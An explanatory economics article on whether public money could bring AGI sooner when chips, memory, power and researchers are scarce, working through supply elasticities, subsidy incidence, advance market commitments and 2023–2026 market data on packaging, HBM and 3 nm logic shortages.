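# Whether extra state money can speed AGI when chips, power and talent are scarce

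## The inputs to frontier AI and who pays for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. There is no agreed test for it, so people track progress mainly by measuring what the best models can do and how much computing power goes into them. A small number of companies, the frontier labs, train those models: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. A state that wanted AGI sooner could add its own money to theirs. But in 2026 the makers of the most important parts were turning customers away, so it is not obvious what the extra money would buy.

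### Compute, electricity and researchers

A frontier model takes three main inputs: compute (the processing capacity for training, improving and running AI models), electricity for the chips, and researchers. So far, more compute has fairly reliably come with better models. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes scale as the dominant story of AI progress and finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months.

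Researchers generally test changes to a model's design, data or training method on small models first, because full-size trials cost too much. They also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data. Once they settle on a recipe, the lab uses a large block of chips for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Running that model for users, called inference, also takes compute, so the lab has to divide its chips between serving customers and developing the next model.

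Final training runs appear to account for a minority of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The shares were about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their finances when they went public in January 2026. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. Still, a state that funded only one giant training run would be paying for the smaller part of the compute bill.

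Researchers cost less than the machines they use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on compute, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The Anthropic numbers come from press reports and are somewhat speculative, but firmer figures from the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai put staff at about 15 and 23 percent of expenses. Staff still matter despite their small share of spending, because chips add little without researchers who have experiments worth running. Those researchers in turn need chips to get much done. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that every team there has people whose "productivity is directly tied to how much compute they have", according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

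The AI industry often measures capacity in gigawatts. One gigawatt of AI capacity means the chips and data centres that together draw one gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because running costs are so small relative to the upfront cost, a lab could pay well over the usual price for electricity with little effect on its total costs. But lacking a power connection when the chips arrive can stop it.

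OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent these machines from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. Those three, together with Meta and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customers, investors and lenders fund the lab, the lab pays rent to the hyperscaler, the hyperscaler buys chips, and the chip designer pays the factories. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the whole year.

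Frontier labs do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20 to 30 percent of the operating total at the end of 2025, and all five leading developers at probably under half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image generators and many other things. A lab can therefore get more compute from chips that would not otherwise exist or from chips that somebody else would have used. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock grew about threefold, so some of its growth came from the second source. A state that paid one lab's compute rent could speed up that lab without increasing the world's supply of chips.

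### What goes into an AI chip

A leading AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. HBM is a stack of layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory, mostly by a process called CoWoS. The chip needs all three, so a data centre can't use a finished logic die without memory.

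The companies that design the chips rely on a few others to manufacture them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies the suppliers of the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM. TSMC produces roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips of all kinds, according to CNAS, and the three memory makers are what remains of more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. These manufacturers in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers.

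Chip factories, or fabs, operate in cleanrooms because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. The part in shortest supply changed more than once between 2023 and 2026, but slow fab construction contributed to each shortage to some degree.

Memory is now the largest component cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. CNAS reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. Phones and laptops also need DRAM and advanced logic, and for some years the AI industry got much of what it wanted by outbidding their manufacturers.

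### Four terms and a bakery

Suppose a town's only bakery has plenty of flour and willing bakers, but its one oven can bake only 100 loaves a day. The oven is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output, so more of any other input adds nothing for now. Loaves sell for $2 each, and the town spends $200 a day on bread. If the council then gives some families a total of $50 a day to spend on bread, the oven still bakes 100 loaves, the price rises to $2.50, and the bakery collects the extra $50. The families with council money may eat more bread, but only because their neighbours eat less.

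Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. Here the price rose by 25 percent and output did not change, so the elasticity is zero. If the bakery had baked five more loaves at the new price, the elasticity would have been 0.2. Lead time is the wait between ordering a good, or starting a project, and having it in use. If a second oven takes six months to arrive, elasticity is close to zero this week but may be large by next year, provided the owner expects people to keep buying bread and so orders the oven.

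The marginal public dollar is one additional dollar of state spending. When chips, power and talent are scarce, that dollar can't increase their supply immediately. If it is spent on expanding capacity, it might increase supply considerably later, unless a company was about to pay for the same expansion anyway, in which case it only saves the company money.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a 2026 post on why compute might get much more expensive, splits the roughly threefold yearly growth in the labs' compute into three factors that multiply together. Better chips contribute 1.4, new fabs 1.2, and wafers taken away from other devices 1.8. By this reckoning, most of the response to spending so far has come from redesigning chips and outbidding other buyers, and very little from new factories. Patel expects outbidding to reach its limit by the end of 2027, when AI will take 86 percent of the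 output of 3 nm, the TSMC manufacturing generation behind most leading AI chips of 2026. He wrote the post under a two-hour time limit, and the exact split could easily be wrong. Even so, outbidding cannot add wafers once AI is using all of them.

### Private and public sums

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added up the capital spending that five companies expected for 2026, using their earnings releases and calls. The table compares those plans with two public budgets.

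| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion | 2026 |
| The five companies together | up to $828 billion | 2026 |
| US defence, all purposes | roughly $1 trillion | current fiscal year |
| US National AI Research Resource | $30 million | fiscal year 2026 |

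Several of the company figures are the upper ends of ranges, and not all of the spending goes to AI. CNAS, which counted Oracle instead of the table's SpaceX, attributed most of such spending to AI infrastructure but gave no more precise share.

Spending commitments for later years are even larger. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total is not comparable to a yearly budget, because about $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that have yet to begin, some of which run for 30 years. The rest includes items such as hardware for Meta's other products and media content for Alphabet and Amazon.

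The usual comparison of public and private spending uses the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Congress approved $30 million to continue it through fiscal year 2026, and CNAS calculated that private companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for each of those dollars. The ratio is a fair argument for giving academics more, but it is nearly useless as a measure of what a state could bring to a race for AGI, because the programme is tiny and has a different purpose. At $38 billion a gigawatt, $30 million would pay for less than one megawatt of capacity, while OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

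The US defence budget, though not an AI budget, better indicates how much the government could spend. One percent of it, about $10 billion, would cover the up-front cost of around a quarter of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, or match what the five companies spend in four or five days. Ten percent would make the US government a buyer on the scale of SpaceX or Meta. A rich state could therefore spend enough to make a difference, but it is unclear how much the sellers could deliver.

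### Four positions

One view is that extra money mostly raises prices for now. CNAS calls the present allocation of chips zero-sum, and Dwarkesh argues that compute supply adjusts far less readily to a jump in demand than metal supply does. Consistent with this, several labs told the journalist Reed Albergotti in spring 2026 that they feared they had spent too little on compute. Albergotti (2026) added in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that supply would have held them back even if they had wanted to spend irresponsibly.

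Some of the same people would say that money does work, but only after years, because the fabs and tools it pays for take time to build. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, and even the EUV tools for them. These buyers have a lot at stake and evidently think that early money can get capacity built sooner, so a state that made a similar offer would not be the first.

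Another view is that a state's other powers matter more than its budget. A government can pursue smugglers, plan supply chains with its allies, and decide who may buy scarce chips. Of the five policy conclusions in the CNAS report, only the one about the research programme includes a request to Congress for more money.

The remaining position is that state money could help if private capital runs short. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies in the table spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. If shareholders and lenders stopped providing money, suppliers would have spare capacity, and public money could buy chips that nobody else was going to buy. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that such a shortage is unlikely soon. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that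 Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. However, Broadcom and Google had agreed to cover part of the losses on most of that debt, so the lenders were relying on those two companies' credit at least as much as Anthropic's.

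## What economic theory predicts when supply is slow to respond

The bakery's oven could not produce one extra loaf, whatever the council spent, but chip supply can increase a little. CNAS reports that TSMC has pushed its 3 nm lines past their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Given several years, chipmakers can also build new fabs. The effect of extra money depends on how much supply grows in response.

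### More spending on the same chips

Suppose the number of chips sold in a year, Q, depends on the price of a chip, P, according to Q = k·P^e, where e is the supply elasticity and k is a constant for the size of the industry. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a model of how AI affects employment, uses the same curve for compute. If the price rises by a small p percent, quantity rises by e·p percent, and total spending, P times Q, rises by roughly the sum of the two, (1 + e)·p percent. A g percent rise in spending therefore raises the price by g/(1 + e) percent and the quantity by g·e/(1 + e) percent.

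If the elasticity of supply is 0.1, 10 percent more spending buys about 0.9 percent more chips, at prices about 9.1 percent higher. Elasticity is larger in the long run, when new factories have had time to open. If it rises to 1, the same 10 percent buys about 5 percent more chips. Both elasticities are illustrative. Suppliers build new factories only if they expect the demand to last, so a one-year surge in public buying gets only the short-run response.

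### When the state is the buyer

Suppose instead that the state orders G chips at the market price. Private demand has elasticity d, meaning that private buyers cut their purchases by d percent when the price rises by one percent. If the order raises the price by p percent, suppliers make e·p percent more chips and private buyers take d·p percent fewer. The price stops rising once these responses together provide G chips. New output therefore supplies G·e/(e + d) of the order, and private buyers give up the remaining G·d/(e + d).

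With a supply elasticity (e) of 0.1 and a demand elasticity (d) of 1, an order for 100,000 chips adds about 9,100 to world output and takes about 90,900 from other buyers. The state pays for eleven chips for each one it adds, or $330,000 per additional chip at $30,000 apiece.

| Supply elasticity (e) | Extra chips from 10% more spending | Price rise from 10% more spending | New chips from a state order of 100,000, if d = 1 | New chips from the same order, if d = 2 |
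|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 9,100 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50,000 | 33,300 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 75,000 | 60,000 |

The state adds less when private demand is more elastic, because private buyers then drop out at a small price rise and suppliers have little reason to make more. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that the elasticity of demand for AI inference will exceed 1, because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. A lab with paying customers waiting may be much less sensitive to chip prices, at least for a year or two, so d could plausibly be above or below 1.

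A subsidy to chip buyers works in a similar way. If the state covers s percent of the price, the price rises by s·d/(e + d) percent, where e is the elasticity of supply and d is the elasticity of demand. With e = 0.1 and d = 1, a 10 percent subsidy raises prices by about 9.1 percent, and buyers keep less than a tenth of the subsidy. Economists use the term incidence for who ends up with the benefit, regardless of who receives the money first.

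The formula treats private buyers as one group, but some stop buying before others. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described how makers of cheap phones stopped buying memory while AI companies kept buying. He said annual smartphone sales had already fallen from 1.4 billion to about 1.1 billion and might fall to 800 million in 2026.

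Suppose that phone makers with a demand elasticity of 2 buy half of all memory, and AI companies with an elasticity of 0.5 buy the other half. If the elasticity of supply, e, is 0.1, then a state order for 100,000 units would draw about 7,400 from new output, 74,100 from phone makers and 18,500 from other AI companies. The memory available for AI would grow by more than 80,000 units, even though world output would barely change. A state could speed up AI this way for as long as phone makers still have memory to give up.

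All of this assumes that prices move. Patel says memory makers have raised their prices sharply but TSMC has not. When a supplier's factories are full and it holds its price down, buyers queue, and whatever the state gets would otherwise have gone to a buyer further back.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined a case like this in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia's older H200 chip and its newer B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the memory supply can't grow at all, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. The B200 is much faster, so the delayed chips would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. The same would be true if a government ordered new H200s for a laboratory at home. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, but IFP found only weak public evidence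 that selling these existing chips would take chips from American buyers.

### Fixed recipes and substitutes

Suppose that each chip needs one logic die, one set of memory stacks and one packaging slot, with no way to use less of one and more of another. This year there are enough logic dies for 120,000 chips, memory for 100,000 and packaging for 150,000, so the industry makes 100,000 chips. If the state pays for another 50,000 packaging slots, the industry still makes 100,000. If it pays for 30,000 more sets of memory instead, output rises by only 20,000, because the logic dies then run out.

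The missing input need not be expensive. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs roughly $50 billion, and that making its chips takes three and a half EUV tools, which together cost about $1.2 billion. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that a rise in the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product, while losing the input can stop production. The size of a budget is therefore a poor guide to its effect, since $50 billion spent on buildings would add no compute if the tools were missing.

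Few recipes are this rigid in practice. Data centers can get power in many ways. Patel lists ship engines, fuel cells and batteries as options for sites that can't get a large gas turbine, and labs can afford them because power is a small part of their costs. HBM is harder to replace. Ordinary DRAM needs less wafer capacity, but for the same length of chip edge it delivers at most 128 gigabytes a second, against about 2,500 for the newest HBM, so most of the processor would sit idle waiting for data.

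Researchers and compute may also replace each other to some extent. A lab short of chips can design its experiments more carefully, and a lab short of people can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

F = (γ·K^r + (1 − γ)·L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

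Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, while a higher σ means that one can replace the other more easily. If the weights are equal and a lab gets ten times as many researchers but no more compute, its research effort hardly changes when σ is near zero. At σ = 0.5 it rises 1.8-fold, and further hiring could not raise it past double its original level. At σ = 2.58 it rises 4.6-fold.

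Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, their estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

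So the same data support both easy substitution and almost none. The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, and they warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the small share of OpenAI's spending that Denain and Wu attribute to final training runs.

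*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a function in which σ equals 1. In this fit, 10 percent more compute goes with about 2 percent more research output, and 10 percent more labour with about 8 percent more. Most of those decades came before labs spent billions on training, so these figures may no longer hold. AI systems that do research add labour without hiring, which makes the value of σ more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when such systems can replace human researchers, but leaves open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back.

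### When suppliers fear a glut

The formulas take the supply curve as given, but a state can also try to shift it. The best argument for trying is that chipmakers, wary after past overexpansion, build less than their customers want. CNAS describes how buyers double-booked orders during the shortages after the COVID-19 pandemic. Manufacturers expanded to meet demand that was partly duplicate orders, and lost money. TSMC and the main memory makers then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand surged.

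Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion if AI demand lasts but only $5 billion if it collapses. If the owner thinks the odds are even, expected earnings are $17.5 billion, so the owner doesn't build it. If the state promises to buy enough output to raise earnings in the bad case to $12 billion, expected earnings rise to $21 billion and the owner builds. The promise costs the state $7 billion if demand collapses and nothing if it lasts, or $3.5 billion on average. A guarantee can therefore achieve more per dollar than a purchase.

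If the owner had put the chance of lasting demand at 70 percent, though, expected earnings would already have been $22.5 billion. The owner would have built the fab anyway, and the guarantee would only have reduced the risk. Some private customers already provide this kind of assurance. CNAS reports that buyers had fully booked TSMC's planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began. According to Patel, Nvidia got most of its 3 nm capacity by signing non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. Nvidia's example shows that firm commitments secure a place in the queue, but not that they speed up supply.

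A state might have more influence further up the supply chain. Patel describes each supplier as building somewhat less than its customer asks for, so the shortfall grows at each step toward ASML. He imagines someone offering ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten EUV tools in two years. He doubts that ASML would accept, or that its suppliers of lenses and light sources could expand quickly if it did. A guarantee can make a firm want to build more, but new lens-makers still can't be trained within a year.

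The most developed work on such guarantees concerns vaccines. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder explain that buyers can bargain down the price once a company has built its factory. Expecting this, the company builds too little. A guarantee made before construction can solve the problem, but its terms matter. If donors only add a fixed sum to the price of each dose, a sole supplier can collect the whole fund with a small factory, though more slowly. Donors who pledged $1.5 billion for a pneumococcal vaccine therefore gave each company a share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply it committed to.

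Coverage of the vaccine in eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Kremer and colleagues are clear that this comparison is not a true counterfactual, since nobody knows what would have happened to the same vaccine without the fund. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), which presents their formal model, also finds that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to market.

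A fixed price also gives companies only a weak incentive to deliver quickly. *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company with a $40 billion contract for a billion courses of vaccine. The company earns the same amount whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes twelve times the capacity. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) concludes that governments in a hurry should pay for capacity directly and carry most of the risk. It also recommends rewarding speed and leaving companies some of the cost, to deter those with no real prospect of success.

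Political pressure held vaccine prices far below the value of the doses, but nothing similar stops memory makers from charging what AI companies will pay. Chipmakers worry more about customers disappearing than about customers bargaining prices down. The advice to pay for capacity instead of units still applies to chips, because a state that wants AGI sooner cares when they arrive.

### When buyers lack credit, or nobody pays

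Public money can also help when a buyer has a good use for chips but can't raise the cash. Patel says that for about four months suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. Then it raised $110 billion from private investors, and they signed. A state loan during those months would have added to world compute only if suppliers had idle capacity or would have built more for a customer with better credit. Otherwise the loan would have moved OpenAI ahead of another buyer.

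A buyer may also be able to borrow but choose not to. Patel says that Anthropic deliberately ordered less compute than it might have used because it feared going bankrupt if revenue disappointed. A state could have encouraged larger orders by agreeing to take over unwanted capacity. Chipmakers would need those orders years ahead to change how much they build, so the offer would do little for a lab that is short of chips today.

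Private companies also underfund some inputs, such as basic research, because they can't keep enough of the benefit. This is a standard reason for public spending, and CNAS applies it to academic computing, where rising prices may shut out university researchers. But when chips are scarce, giving more to academics leaves fewer for everyone else, so the gain depends on whether the academics' work speeds up the field more than the work it displaces.

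Refined minerals are another candidate. Akimitsu finds that one country produces almost all gallium, even though it is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so governments could pay for refineries elsewhere. These would be valuable protection against an interruption in supply, but they add no compute while gallium keeps flowing, so a state shouldn't expect them to bring AGI any sooner.

### A different leader at the same pace

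Suppose two labs each have 300,000 chips, and state money shifts 100,000 from one to the other. The total is unchanged, but the favoured lab now has 400,000 and its rival 200,000. If a lab's research progress grows with the square root of its compute, the favoured lab moves about 15 percent faster and its rival about 18 percent slower, so their combined progress falls slightly. A government that mainly wants its own lab to win might still think this a good use of money.

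Whether AGI then arrives sooner depends on how freely ideas move between labs. If labs copy each other within weeks, the date depends on their combined effort, and the transfer does not bring it forward. If they keep their methods secret, the date depends more on the leading lab, and concentrating chips there could bring it forward even with no increase in supply. The square root is an assumption, though Whitfill and Wu allow for something similar because people and machines working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

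Other governments would probably respond. Ahuja and colleagues note that one country's orders leave others with shortages or higher prices when supply can't expand, but help them when it can, because larger factories fill their orders sooner. If two states bid for a fixed number of chips, they would spend heavily and cancel out each other's efforts, but if they financed new fabs, each would add to the supply both could buy.

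### The size of the elasticities

Theory gives the form of these results but not the values of e, d and σ, and the results depend almost entirely on those values. For example, at d = 1, raising e from 0.1 to 1 increases the number of new chips from 9,100 to 50,000.

Estimates for other goods offer limited help. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10 percent tax credit for buying equipment raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, which implied a short-run supply elasticity of around 1. The subsidy formula gives a 5 percent increase for e = 1 and d = 1, which is within that range. The effect was largest for goods with long order backlogs, which AI chips have. But *Tax incentives, material inputs, and the supply curve for capital equipment* finds that the link between tax incentives and prices disappears after accounting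 for what equipment makers paid for their own inputs.

Experts can also underestimate how much supply can grow. According to Ahuja and colleagues, vaccine production capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, although many people in industry had believed that year that there were hard limits on production. They call supply elasticity "a policy variable" because governments can raise it by stockpiling parts or building spare capacity in advance. But Pfizer delivered only half the doses it had projected for 2020, and a chip fab is much harder to build than a vaccine line.

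Measuring e for chips is difficult because demand and supply move together. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) estimates the elasticity of electricity supply using weather, which changes how much power people want without changing the power stations much. Chip demand has no obvious equivalent. Prices alone can also mislead. House and Shapiro show in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* that a temporary subsidy raises the underlying value of long-lived equipment by the full amount of the subsidy, whatever the supply elasticity, because buyers rush to purchase while it lasts. A sharp price rise during a rush for chips is therefore poor evidence that factories can't respond, and researchers need production figures to find out whether they did.

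## Market records of which inputs were scarce from 2023 to 2026

Before spending, a state would need to know which input is limiting progress towards AGI. The limiting input changed several times between 2023 and 2026. Sales data, prices and company statements give roughly the following sequence.

| Period | Scarcest input | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Advanced packaging | Industry reports for 2023, then Epoch AI's estimates of component use |
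| 2024 and 2025 | Power and data centres | Company statements and CNAS's reading of the industry |
| 2025, especially the second half | HBM | Epoch AI's estimates and memory makers' full order books |
| 2026 | 3 nm logic and all kinds of memory | Refused orders, memory prices and company statements |

Packaging and power could both be scarce in 2024 because packaging limits how many chips factories can finish, and power limits how many of those chips customers can run.

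### How Epoch AI estimates component use

Chip designers don't disclose how much of each component they use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates component use by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer sold. Chips use up their parts weeks before they are sold, so it dates the demand to about ten weeks before the sale for logic and eight weeks for HBM and packaging. It then adds chips that designers made but could not sell, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that American export restrictions left unsold in April 2025. It multiplies the number of chips by the parts in each one and allows for parts that fail during production.

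Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component with a different method. For logic wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into processor chips, it divides TSMC's revenue by an estimated price. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90 percent of world capacity, the world total is about 445,000. For HBM, it divides one supplier's revenue by its market share, so if a company sells $3 billion and has half the market, the whole market is $6 billion. For CoWoS packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity.

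Most of Epoch AI's estimates are close to outside figures. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers in 2024 at 192,000, and Epoch AI put it at 187,000. Their estimates for Google that year are much further apart, at 70,000 and 51,000 respectively, possibly because JP Morgan counted other chips made through Google's partner Broadcom. Quarterly estimates are less reliable than annual ones, since a delay of a few weeks can move production from one quarter to the next.

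### Packaging, memory and logic up to 2025

The table shows the four designers' estimated share of world supply.

| Component | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

TSMC's advanced packaging capacity was nearly all in use at the start of 2025. The company then expanded it from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 within a year, and the chip designers' share of it fell. Stocks of one type of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, built up in mid-2025, but the type needed for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips stayed scarce.

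HBM became scarcer over the same months. The four designers spent about $12 billion on it in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. Market growth accounts for about $17 billion of the designers' $19.5 billion increase, and lower spending by other buyers accounts for the other $2.5 billion. Because these figures are in dollars, part of the growth may reflect more expensive types of HBM rather than more memory. Even so, HBM makers seem to have responded to AI demand mostly by selling more, and only slightly by shifting supply from other customers.

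In the first quarter of 2025, the HBM market shrank by about $1 billion from the previous quarter, yet the four designers bought roughly $0.7 billion more. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and then largely stopped buying. The American designers' gain that quarter came more from the controls than from new production, though the stockpiling makes the change look larger than it was.

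Advanced logic was easier to get. The *Methodology* puts the four designers' share of leading-edge wafers (the 3 and 5 nm generations) at about 7 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025, while Epoch AI's announcement of the data gives about 11 percent for both years. On either estimate, phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the wafers, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those products. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers together. TSMC also had some spare capacity, since CNAS reports that its 3 nm lines ran at only about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025.

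The shares measure who got the components, but not whether there were enough of them. Epoch AI infers the supply of HBM and logic from what suppliers sold, so an idle production line would not appear in the total. A 97 percent share of HBM means that the designers had almost no other buyers left to outbid. Evidence that the factories were also full has to come from the memory makers, who said they had sold out.

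### Power in 2024 and 2025

The component data do not cover data centres or electricity, so they cannot show whether power was a tighter limit than chips. CNAS calls power the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and notes that Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on an October 2025 earnings call that demand had again exceeded supply even as the company brought more capacity online.

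If power had been the main limit everywhere, chips would probably have piled up somewhere. In January 2026, Nvidia held finished products worth $8.8 billion at production cost. Epoch AI estimates that about $2.5 billion of that was H200 chips probably meant for China, and that most of the rest was about to ship. These figures can't rule out a power shortage among Nvidia's customers, because Nvidia counts a chip as sold once a customer has bought it, even if it then sits in a warehouse awaiting a power connection.

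### Logic and memory in 2026

In 2026 the leading chip designers moved to 3 nm at about the same time. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3, Google's newest chips, and the processors and networking chips that go around them all came to need the same production lines. The paper estimates that AI takes just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027, the figure that Dwarkesh uses. The shortage therefore came partly from the designers' choice of manufacturing generation and partly from growing demand.

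TSMC's 3 nm lines have been full or nearly full since late 2025, and the company reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, according to CNAS. When sales of the older H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity reserved for those chips to Rubin, which already had confirmed American orders. Nvidia would have had less reason to do this with access to spare capacity.

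Some wafers could still be moved from smartphones to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5 percent of phone makers' 3 nm wafers in 2026 would be enough for about 100,000 more Rubin chips, and moving 25 percent would be enough for about 700,000, if there were enough HBM and packaging.

The memory shortage spread from HBM to ordinary DRAM. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and that prices of flash memory, which stores data long-term, rose more than 300 percent. The DRAM price increases made ordinary DRAM about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more so. According to Chiam and colleagues, memory makers therefore lost their financial reason to switch production to HBM, and AI companies would probably have to pay more for HBM.

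Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent fall in consumer shipments of phones and computers would free memory equal to only about 3 percent of 2026 DRAM demand. A 25 percent fall would free about 7 percent, which in bits is nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed production capacity could meet only around a quarter of that demand.

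SK Hynix warned in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It also said that long-term agreements covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, so almost half could still be open to other buyers. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) made a stronger claim in August, but its unnamed industry sources said only that makers had finished much of their allocation talks for 2027. A state offering money in late 2026 would therefore have been too late for much of the 2027 supply, but perhaps not for all of it.

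### Rental prices

CNAS found that the H100, a 2023 Nvidia chip, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Rental prices for AI chips normally fall as better chips come out. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a three-year-old chip should rent for a little less than half its original price. Prices for newer chips also rose. An index from the data company Silicon Data put an hour on Nvidia's B200 at about $4.40 in January 2026 and $5.04 in mid-March.

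Chiam and colleagues also tried to rent small groups of chips from every specialist AI cloud company they knew, but other customers had already taken everything.

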